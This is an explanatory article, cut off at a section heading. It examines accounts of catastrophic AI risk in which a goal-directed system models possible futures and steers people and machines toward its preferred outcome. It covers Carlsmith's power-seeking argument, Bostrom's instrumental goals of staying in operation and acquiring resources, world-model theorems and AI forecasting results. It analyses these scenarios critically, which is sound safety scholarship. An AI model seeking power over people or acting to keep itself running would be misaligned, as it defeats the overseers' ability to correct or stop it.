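# How a goal-directed general AI could model possible futures and steer people and robots toward them

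## What these accounts say and what they take for granted

Some accounts of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) describe a single, very capable system that works out possible futures, ranks them, and acts through people and machines to bring about the one it ranks highest. Writers on AI safety use this scenario to explain how software with no body of its own could have large effects. The scenario draws on decision theory, control engineering and AI research, and is easiest to follow with a harmless example.

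Suppose a county asks an AI to get a closed road bridge reopened. The AI has an email account, a budget, permission to hire and an inspection report that lists two cracked bearings. It does the job the way a good county engineer already does. It works out several ways the next year could go: the county patches the bearings and the bridge opens in June, a full replacement takes until September, or the inspector rejects the work and the bridge stays shut through the winter. It judges how likely each outcome is under each action it could take, and how good each outcome would be. Then it sends the inspector calculations, collects bids from contractors, books a crane and has a drone photograph the new bearings. When the crane firm cancels, the AI changes the plan.

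### The basic words

The AI in the story is an agent, a system that takes in observations and chooses actions. An agent is goal-directed if it chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them and adapts when circumstances change. A state is a description of how things are at one moment, in whatever detail the agent uses. For example, the bearings are cracked, the permit is pending, and half the budget is left. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a "possible future" is a trajectory that starts now. The agent's horizon is how far ahead it looks, here about a year.

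The world model is whatever lets the agent predict the results of its actions. It may be a separate part of the system or only implicit in how the system behaves. The self-model is the part of the world model that describes the agent's own abilities, situation and future actions. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed, so it covers what to do if the crane firm cancels as well as what to do if everything goes to schedule. An actor is any person, robot or program that carries out a step of the plan, such as the inspector or the drone. Feedback means measuring the result of an action and using it to correct the next one.

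All of this can be written out exactly for a small enough problem. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) study an agent that moves around a square grid. The state s is the agent's position, and the action a is a step up, down, left or right. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each step from each position, and a trajectory is the list of pairs (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), …, up to a fixed limit. Much of the difficulty starts because nobody can write out the states of a county in this way.

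A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for more preferred. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the agent takes that action:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

Say a June opening is worth 100, a September opening 40 and a winter closure 0. Patching the bearings gives a 50% chance of June, 20% of September and 30% of winter closure. Replacing them gives 30%, 65% and 5%. The expected utility is 50 + 8 = 58 for patching and 30 + 26 = 56 for replacing, so an agent that maximizes expected utility patches the bearings.

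*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) gives a looser and more defensible version of the account, which does not need an agent that does this sum. A system does what Carlsmith calls "agentic planning" if it uses models of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. It has "strategic awareness" if those models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. The third condition is that the system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning does not require a written-out utility function, long-term or unchanging goals, or even a single program, since many parts that do not plan could together make up a planner. The system only has to come close enough to planning that people can predict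 its behaviour by treating it as a planner.

So the account does not depend on whether today's AI systems have a utility function. The definition still excludes many systems. A thermostat is not a planner, and neither is a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it produces the plan in order to choose actions that serve its own objectives. MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, does qualify. The Go program AlphaGo also plans, but it models only the game, so it has no strategic awareness. Carlsmith lists a lack of clarity about these concepts among the most likely ways for the whole argument to mislead.

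### Prediction and steering

Probabilities and utilities had separate roles in the bridge sum. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares build on that separation in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define intelligence by the work it does, which they divide into prediction and steering. Prediction is assigning probabilities to what will happen, and steering is choosing actions that make some futures more likely. The stock market, for example, predicts short-term share prices, while the chess program Stockfish steers its games against humans to checkmate, whatever moves they try.

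As AI systems improve, their predictions become more alike, but their goals do not necessarily do so. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, "Accuracy converges; steering does not." If two systems get good at predicting the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky, both will expect blue, grey or night-dark and neither will expect plaid, because every guess can be scored against the same sky. Goals have no such score, so skill alone does not determine them. Opposing generals, for example, can be equally skilled and want opposite things.

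In the bridge example, if every probability stays the same but the value of a September opening rises from 40 to 70, patching scores 64 and replacing scores 75.5, so the agent now replaces the bearings. Two agents can therefore agree on every forecast and still choose different plans. More data and computing power may correct a bad forecast without any special effort from engineers, but nothing comparable corrects a bad goal. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction between forecasts and goals with a theorem in decision theory, on which an agent that pursues outcomes efficiently behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function.

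The claim that good predictors converge applies only to minds that start from the same information. Two good forecasters who have read different emails from the county can disagree about the inspector for months. Although the destination can vary freely, some steering skills are useful for any destination, as Yudkowsky and Soares grant in a footnote. A driving lesson, for example, helps wherever the pupil wants to go.

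Yudkowsky and Soares add that real AI systems need not have separate modules for prediction and steering, because good prediction itself takes planning. Someone trying to predict a physical system may have to design an experiment, find halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. They therefore doubt that anyone can build a trustworthy superintelligence (a system far beyond human ability) that only predicts. The bridge AI faces this problem when it has to predict whether the inspector would accept a patch. The obvious way to find out is to ask, but asking may change the answer. Because prediction and steering may not be separate, an examiner also cannot expect to find a system's goals stored in one place.

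Prediction can be measured, and Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a way to measure steering too. If an agent could have ended up with any of N outcomes, and n of them rank at least as high by its own preferences as the one it got, the agent has exerted log₂(N/n) bits of optimization. For example, if the county's year could go in 1,024 equally weighted ways and only 4 are at least as good as what happened, that is log₂ 256, or 8 bits. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits.

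In the comments under the essay, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected that a tiny target is trivial to find when the whole search space slopes towards it, while a larger one can be practically impossible to find when the slopes lead elsewhere. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that, without limits on what counts as a preference, any behaviour optimizes something. Yudkowsky answered that talk of preferences is justified when it lets an observer predict events in advance. This is a good reply, and it means that anyone who claims to see steering must name the destination first and then check whether events lead there. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a follow-up from the same year, Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate optimization power exactly for the vast majority of real problems.

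Another idea from the 2008 essay shapes most later writing. Someone playing the chess computer Deep Blue could predict its victory far more easily than its moves. Later accounts therefore tend to state the outcome confidently and the steps vaguely. That approach was reasonable for Deep Blue, because the rules were fixed and there were past games to learn from, but neither is true for an AI acting on a whole society.

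### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave this warning before the theory existed, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He started from checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener argued that people may be able to correct a machine in principle but not in practice, because it finishes before anyone understands what it is doing and their feedback comes too late. In his example, a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible bankrupts its owner with bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interrupt a machine, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it." The factory doesn't model the future or itself, and it doesn't influence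 anyone. Speed and a badly chosen purpose are enough to do the damage, so a system could fail most of the tests below and still be dangerous in the way Wiener described.

In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky shifted attention from the machine's speed to its ability to reach unlikely outcomes, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom then gave the argument its standard form. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claimed that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. This claim about which minds are possible leaves open which goals a given training method will produce. Bostrom also argued that agents with many different final goals would share instrumental goals, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, because these help with almost any final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) groups most of these instrumental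 goals as power-seeking. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) contains a well-known takeover scenario and also describes the ideal agent behind these arguments. The agent assigns every possible world a probability and a utility, updates the probabilities as evidence comes in, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Bostrom says that nobody can build it. Even a black-and-white screen of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 2^1,000,000 possible pictures, more than the number of computations anyone expects the observable universe ever to perform. Every real system has to approximate the ideal agent, so conclusions about that agent apply only to the extent that the approximation is good.

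### Eight questions for a judge

Someone who has to decide whether the account fits a particular system, or a particular story about one, can ask the following.

1. Can the system represent the situation in enough detail to tell apart the futures that matter? For the bridge, "permit pending" and "permit refused" must not blur together.
2. Can it predict, with roughly the right probabilities, what would follow from its actions, including what particular people would do?
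3. Does it rank outcomes consistently enough for the ranking to explain its behaviour?
4. Can it find a good plan among far more plans than it could ever check, and find it in time?
5. Does it have an accurate model of itself, so that it does not promise the county work it cannot do?
6. Can it get people to carry out steps, when those people have their own aims and know things it does not?
7. Can it get reliable work out of robots, other programs and other AI agents?
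8. Does it notice when events leave the plan, and correct course before the errors pile up or somebody stops it?

The answers to these questions depend too much on one another for us to give each a probability and multiply. Strength in one area can also make up for weakness in another; for example, an agent that checks its results every hour can get by with poor forecasts.

Researchers have begun to test parts of this list. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. Its moves got worse as the grids got larger and had more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect if the goal was guiding the moves. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. It still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs after the researchers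 removed the door. Using probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity, the researchers recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the model's upcoming moves.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, compared what a model represents with what the same model does. They estimated its beliefs with probes and its preferences from its choices, then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move under those beliefs. Over 3,194 decisions, the average loss was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned in text. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported a wall in its path and then walked into it. The exact figures should be treated with caution because the estimated preferences predicted only 29.2% of moves in held-out states before reasoning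 and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to assume that an agent will act on the right information just because it has it. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) examines the related question of whether planning fails because the agent has first lost track of the state of the world.

Researchers can also test the questions about people, machines and correction separately, on harmless tasks with a clear measure of success. The speculative part is a single system that does all eight things at once, for months or years, while some people try to stop it, and whose goal makes power over those people worth seeking. Experiments on small grids cannot settle questions about that combination. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in April 2021, and at more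 than 10% a year later. Both estimates rest on his own judgement of six linked premises.

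## Representing possible futures

An agent cannot choose between two futures that look the same in its model. How it models the world therefore limits what it can predict, prefer and plan. AI researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs a world model, and a 2025 theorem settles part of that disagreement.

### States, observations and branches

Researchers usually write the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting in a world that it sees only in part. Zhu (2026) uses it throughout *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, a tutorial from October 2026. At each time t the world is in a state sₜ, which the agent may be unable to see. The agent receives an observation oₜ, such as an email or a photograph, and takes an action aₜ. The world then moves to a new state. Two sets of probabilities describe this:

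p(oₜ | sₜ), the chance of each observation in a given state

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action

The second set holds the transition probabilities. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If a contractor's resentment over an unpaid bill from last year affects their bid, the state has to include that resentment.

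The AI can use these probabilities to build a tree of possible futures, starting from the present state and branching once for every action and every result it could have. The probability of a path, given the actions on it, is the product of the transition probabilities along it. If the county approves the permit with probability 0.8 and the crane then arrives with probability 0.9, the path through both events has probability 0.72. With three possible actions a week and two possible results for each, there are 6 branches after one week, 36 after two and about 3 × 10⁴⁰ after a year. Later sections cover how to search such a tree. A good choice of state makes the tree smaller, because branches that reach the same state can merge. For example, whether the permit arrived in week three or week five may make no difference by August. Merging "permit pending" with "permit refused" would also shrink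 the tree, but the AI could then not tell whether to wait for the inspector or start a new application.

When an agent cannot see the state, it can keep a belief state, which is a probability for each state given everything observed and done so far. Suppose the AI thinks on Monday night that there is a 20% chance the county has approved the permit. A pending permit has a 25% chance of approval each day, and once the county has approved it, there is a 50% chance each day of a confirming email. Before Tuesday's post, the chance of approval has risen to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40. If Tuesday passes without an email, Bayes' rule gives

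0.40 × 0.5 / (0.40 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 1) = 0.25

The AI learned something from an empty inbox only because it had a model of when emails arrive. Zhu also lets the probabilities depend on the environment, such as the county. The AI usually has to infer both how the county operates and the status of the permit from the same emails.

### What the model predicts

Nobody can write out the true states of a county, so engineers have to choose something else for a learned model to predict. The most direct choice is the next observation, given the history and the action. For a robot with a camera, that is the next video frame. The model's predictions are easy to check against what the camera then records, and each example gives the model a lot of information to learn from. Zhu points out that a robot arm's action may be only seven numbers, while a video frame can contain millions of pixel values. The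 internet also holds far more video than anyone could collect from robots.

A model that predicts video uses computation on irrelevant details, such as every ripple in the river under a bridge. Video also rarely comes with a record of the actions behind it. A model trained on such video predicts what usually happens, averaged over whatever the people in the videos were doing, but a planner needs predictions of what would happen if it acted differently. Engineers can add an inverse dynamics model, which infers each action from the observations before and after it. Genie, a video model from 2024, instead learns its own codes for actions from unlabelled video, but engineers still have to connect those codes to real commands.

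A model can also compress the history into a short list of numbers, called a latent representation, and predict only how those numbers will change, as MuZero does when it plans. The representation can leave out details such as ripples, so prediction takes less computation, but nothing guarantees that it keeps what matters. An encoder that turns every situation into the same constant makes prediction perfect but useless, a failure called collapse. LeWorldModel (2026) prevents collapse by pushing the representations towards a spread-out, bell-shaped distribution. V-JEPA 2 (2025) also predicts representations of video without reconstructing the pixels, while the older Dreamer has to reconstruct its observations from the compressed version.

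Compression can also fail less visibly, by keeping what is easy to predict and dropping what the agent needs. Zhu's test for this is "control sufficiency", which requires that an agent that sees only the compressed version be able to do as well as one that sees the full history. Whether a representation passes depends on the task. A representation could be sufficient for reopening the bridge but contain nothing about the bats that nest under it. An agent using it could do as well at reopening the bridge as one with the full history, but it could not represent any harm it did to the bats.

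Language models get their world models as a by-product. They learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and much of the text they learn from describes actions and their consequences. If a record of an agent's work is written as text, in the order task, observation, action, observation and so on, then predicting the whole record takes two abilities:

p(oₜ₊₁, aₜ | hₜ, g) = π(aₜ | hₜ, g) × p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, g)

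Here hₜ is the history and g is the task. The first factor is a policy and the second is a world model, and one network can learn both. The main strength of these models is breadth. A language model's training text covers permits, cranes and county politics, so engineers don't have to build a simulator of each. There is also some evidence that these models learn the structure behind the sequences they predict. Researchers found a representation of the board in Othello-GPT, which was trained only on sequences of moves in the game Othello. But a plausible continuation can still be a wrong prediction. Zhu warns that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions when someone intervenes in an unfamiliar way, or over many steps. Some developers therefore train language models further on records of interaction. WebWorld (2026), for example, simulates websites so that other agents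 can practise on them.

Newer systems mix these approaches. DreamZero (2026) generates a robot's future observations and actions together, but leaves long-horizon reasoning for later work. Cosmos 3 (2026) maps the actions of differently built robots into a shared latent space. Fast-WAM (2026) learns to predict both video and actions, but can act without generating video. Zhu reports that it performs competitively with systems that generate both. Learning to predict the future can therefore improve an agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't predict a future before it acts.

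### Does an agent need a model?

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from a loop of perceiving and acting, without internal representations. A bridge AI built on this principle would check the county's website whenever the permit's status mattered, instead of keeping an estimate that could go out of date. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) grant that later work largely seemed to support Brooks's view, because engineers built agents that handle a wide range of tasks without learning an explicit model.

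However, looking at the world reveals only its present state. The AI can learn from the website that the permit is pending, but not what would happen if it booked the crane today. Brooks's approach therefore suits actions that are cheap, quick and easy to undo, because trying them takes little more time or money than predicting their results.

People who thought a model was necessary used to cite the "good regulator" theorem from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). In the theorem, a regulator responds to events, and the event and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as optimal if it makes the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome, because if two of them led to different outcomes, shifting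 some probability from one response to the other would lower the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator therefore picks one response per event. Its responses are then a function of the events, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

This is a very weak sense of "model", because a function can give the same answer every time. A locked barrier regulates traffic perfectly by keeping the number of cars on the bridge at zero in all weather, yet it contains no information about the weather. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* says that the 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations but makes misleading claims. According to johnswentworth (2023), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the proof shows that an optimal regulator without needless noise is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the state of the system and then responds to it. The optimal regulator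 itself need not reconstruct anything internally. The same post gives a modified theorem with conditions under which the regulator must build an internal model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as if it had a model, even when no model is apparent. Because this result is about what observers can do, it poses little challenge to Brooks's position.

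### Reading a model out of an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove the stronger result that anyone can recover a world model from a sufficiently competent agent's behaviour. They define a world model as a set of estimated transition probabilities close to the true ones.

Richens and colleagues make strict assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees all of them, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions to choose from, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. A goal is a list of sub-goals to reach in order, such as "get to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or several such lists joined by "or". The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest list. The agent doesn't act at random, and it has a failure rate δ (delta), meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its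 chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's inner workings or training.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose each photograph a drone takes of the bearings has probability P of being sharp, which the drone's software may or may not have learned. The drone is given the goal of either showing a green light and then taking ten photographs of which at most k are sharp, or showing a red light and then taking ten of which more than k are sharp. It must pick a light before it takes any photographs. If k is 0, red is the obvious choice, and if k is 10, only green can succeed. As k rises from 0 to 10, a competent drone switches from red to green at some point.

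If P is 0.7, the chance of at most six sharp photographs is about 35%, and the chance of at most seven is about 62%. The best choice is red up to k = 6 and green from k = 7, so the switching point gives an estimate of 7/10 = 0.7. A drone with a failure rate of 0.1 must also switch at k = 7, because the worse option falls too far short of the better one at both k = 6 and k = 7. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so its choices would narrow P only to between 0.6 and 0.8. Repeating this procedure for every state, action and result recovers the whole table of transition probabilities.

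A goal with m attempts has depth 2m + 1. Written in terms of depth, the gap between the estimate P̂ and the true probability P is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, at depth 51. At depth 501, it is at most √(0.5/450), or about 0.033. Increasing the depth tenfold cuts this bound by a factor of about three. Greater depth can also compensate for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9, which might achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, still reveals P to within 0.1 at depth 501.

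This answers Brooks for one class of agents. The drone has to commit to a light before there is anything to look at, so perceiving and reacting will not help it. One could object that these goals amount to bets, and that an agent that reliably picks the better bet obviously encodes the odds. The objection has some merit, but the proof needs only about n such goals for each probability, and Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also work.

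The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove separately that the choices of an agent that is perfect at reaching a desired state in the next step put no limits on the transition probabilities. Any choices such an agent makes would also be optimal in a world where every action had the same effects, and in that world the probabilities could be anything. An agent can act well one step ahead by knowing which action is best, without knowing how likely any action is to work. So Brooks's position still holds for purely reactive agents, and agents need a model once their goals take several steps.

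### The experiment and the 2026 extension

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount, and then queried them with goals of increasing depth. At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the goal depth that an agent could handle well, as in the theorem. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200 and then stayed there, because deeper questions could not extract knowledge that the agents did not have.

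The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals and so did not meet the theorem's condition on failure rates. This is encouraging for its use on real systems. However, these agents already had an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the method can extract an existing model but is not evidence that agents without an explicit model develop one.

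*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original theorem's assumptions. The extended theorem covers agents that choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. An agent allowed to fail half the time could toss a coin between red and green, and its choices would then carry no information. Allowing randomness loosens the error bound. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 501, the error is at most about 0.046 instead of 0.033. Cifuentes also shows that if the agent does not choose at random, simpler goals with only two branches are enough, such as "either get three sharp photographs in a row or get one blurred one".

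The result still holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the required attempts, and only the first decision requires any knowledge. As Cifuentes points out, the result could fail if the agent were penalized for slowness. It can also fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state. For example, "get the permit approved" requires knowledge of permits, but "receive an email that says the permit is approved" may require only knowledge of emails. This matters because people who train an agent can usually reward it only for what somebody observed.

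### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A large enough collection of good habits would contain the same information. They compare their result with theorems like the one in the previous section, which shows that an efficient agent behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function. Someone can fit beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts purely at random, so the fit alone doesn't show whether the agent has learned how the world works. The new theorem makes it possible to recover facts about the world from the agent's policy, but not the reasoning behind its choices.

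A bigger gap for anyone worried about accidents is that the theorem guarantees knowledge of common events, whether or not they matter, but not of rare disasters. Suppose each lift with the crane has a one in a thousand chance of dropping its load. At depth 501 with δ = 0.1, the bound allows an error of about 0.0021, twice the probability itself, so an agent could treat the accident as impossible and still count as highly competent. The bound would guarantee an error no larger than a tenth of that probability only if the agent could handle goals of about 222,000 sub-goals.

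The theorem also covers agents that pursue new goals in a familiar environment. If two things always happen together there, an agent can pursue any goal without knowing which of them causes the other. It would need to know which is the cause if somebody changed one of them. Richens and colleagues combine the theorem with an earlier result to conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

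The assumptions also fail in a real county, where officials change the rules and some changes, such as a bridge collapse, can't be undone. The theorem is good evidence that an agent that is generally competent over many steps has a model, but an AI's success at paperwork doesn't show that it has an accurate model of a whole society. Richens and colleagues also conclude that no agent can be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks in a domain whose workings can't feasibly be learned. An agent there will have to learn some things as it acts, at the speed of the real world.

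### Testing what a model covers

A judge can use the same method on a real system. The method needs only the system's choices, so it also works on a commercial model whose internal workings are secret. The judge would first list the transitions the plan depends on, such as a refused permit or a cancelled crane, then build a harmless simulation in which their true frequencies are known.

The judge could use Cifuentes's two-branch goals for this, asking an agent to commit in advance to either three successful crane bookings in a row or one failed booking. If bookings succeed with probability p, the first target is more likely when p³ is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 0.68. With four bookings in a row, the threshold is about 0.72. An agent that always picks the more likely target, and that accepts three in a row but refuses four, is acting as if p is between 0.68 and 0.72. The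 judge can then compare that range with the true frequency and with the figure the agent gives when asked directly.

An agent may do badly because it lacks the knowledge it needs or because it fails to act on knowledge it has. Okcu and colleagues, for example, saw a model report a wall and then walk into it. Probes of the system's internal activity can help separate these cases, although Richens and colleagues caution that a successful probe can leave it unclear whether the world model is in the agent or in the probe.

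The judge can test whether an agent plans with its model by changing one fact and watching how the agent responds. Suppose the agent learns that the crane firm has stopped working on Fridays. If it plans with a model, it should reschedule the dependent jobs at once, including ones it has never moved before. An agent that acts from habit will probably book the crane for a few more Fridays before it adjusts. The test also covers unfamiliar interventions, where Zhu considers language models least reliable.

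Average accuracy is a poor way to score such tests. Zhu notes that errors in situations the agent gets into can matter more than larger errors elsewhere, so a model that predicts the river perfectly and the permit office badly should fail. To test rare events, the judge should not wait for them to happen by chance, but can start the simulation with the load already slipping and check whether the agent's choices fit what would happen next. This method cannot test events the judge has not thought of, because nobody can write an either-or goal about a state missing from their list.

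## Estimating which futures are likely

The bridge AI chose to patch the bearings because it gave that plan a 50% chance of a June opening. If the true chances of a June opening and a winter closure were both 40%, the AI should have replaced the bearings instead. AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on short-range questions about public events. But to steer events, an agent has to know what would happen if it acted, and forecasting tournaments hardly test that.

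### Scoring forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Good forecasts also have to distinguish the events that happen from the ones that don't. In a county that refuses 30% of permit applications, a forecaster that gives every application a 30% chance of refusal is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which applications are more likely to be refused.

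A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, which people can use to compare forecasters or to train an AI. The obvious rule is to pay out whatever probability the forecaster gave to the thing that happened. Suppose an AI believes that a permit has an 80% chance of arriving this week. If it reports 80%, it earns 0.8 when the permit arrives and 0.2 when it doesn't, for an average of

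0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If the AI reports 100%, its reward averages 0.80. Training on this linear reward would therefore teach the AI to claim certainty. The online companion to If Anyone Builds It makes the same point but prints 0.64 instead of 0.68 because it leaves out the second term.

The logarithmic score solves the problem by paying the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. This number is never above zero, and it drops steeply as the probability approaches zero. With a true chance of 80%, the averages are

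reporting 80%: 0.8 × ln 0.80 + 0.2 × ln 0.20 ≈ −0.50

reporting 99%: 0.8 × ln 0.99 + 0.2 × ln 0.01 ≈ −0.93

Claiming 99% gains the AI about 0.2 when the permit arrives and costs it about 3.0 when it doesn't.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting what it believes. The Brier score is also strictly proper. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. In the permit example, it averages 0.160 for reporting 80% and 0.196 for reporting 99%. Another advantage of the log score is that splitting a question into parts doesn't change the total. If the AI gives the permit a probability of 0.8, and the crane 0.9 if the permit is granted, the probability of both is 0.72, and log 0.72 = log 0.8 + log 0.9.

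A proper rule makes honest reporting the best strategy on average, but it doesn't determine what a system will learn from limited training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, using five strictly proper rules, and tested them on 965 other questions. Training improved the model's Brier score from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173, depending on the rule. Because 28.5% of the test events happened, a constant forecast of 28.5% would have scored about 0.204. Training with the best rule more than doubled the model's margin over that forecast.

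Calibration depended more on the choice of rule. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the log score, but only to 0.095 with a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### How well AI systems forecast

Since 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus has compared AI forecasters, which it calls bots, with professional human forecasters. A typical bot searches the news, passes what it finds to one or more language models and combines their answers. Most of the scores below come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the last comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of 0 would mean the bot and professional teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did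 better.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | (p = 0.935) |

Until mid-2025 the bots showed no sign of catching up, and Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.00001 for the professionals' lead in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the lead had almost vanished, with a p-value of 0.935. This means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time. It doesn't prove that they are equal, but any remaining difference is probably small compared with the gap in 2025.

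These tournaments are well designed. In spring 2026, Metaculus had ten professionals answer 99 of the bots' 297 questions, hid their forecasts from the bots, and picked the ten bots for the team by their results on the other questions. Nobody knew the answers yet, so the bots could not have memorized them. The professionals did better on 64% of the shared questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. Individual professionals also did better against the bots than you would expect from the team scores. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and according to Wilson four of the ten still did in summer.

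A second comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. It uses the benchmark introduced in *ForecastBench* (2024), which collects new questions every day from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and public data. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41). It was also the first AI system to rank above their median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. But the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the institute had to adjust for how hard each set was, and it says this adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

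Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair. *Not So Fast* also points out that forecasters on ForecastBench see a recent market price for each market question, and that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with those prices.

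*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score a forecaster would get by submitting the market price unchanged. In August 2026, that score was 70.93 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better. The benchmark's own test models typically scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't, and the lower score is barely better than answering 50% every time. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the price. Cassi's system scored 5.67 points better than the price, and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 4.67 points better, but neither lead was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The index therefore measures how much a forecaster adds to a market, and nearly all entries add nothing. The Metaculus results are better evidence for the claim that AI forecasters have caught up.

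Much of the bots' skill comes from researching the question. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave four older Claude models only the text of questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On events after their training data ended, the models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, where lower is better, compared with 0.216 for a constant forecast at the average rate. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He has since changed his mind, though he now works with an AI forecasting company. In one case that company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

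### Why this is not foresight over decades

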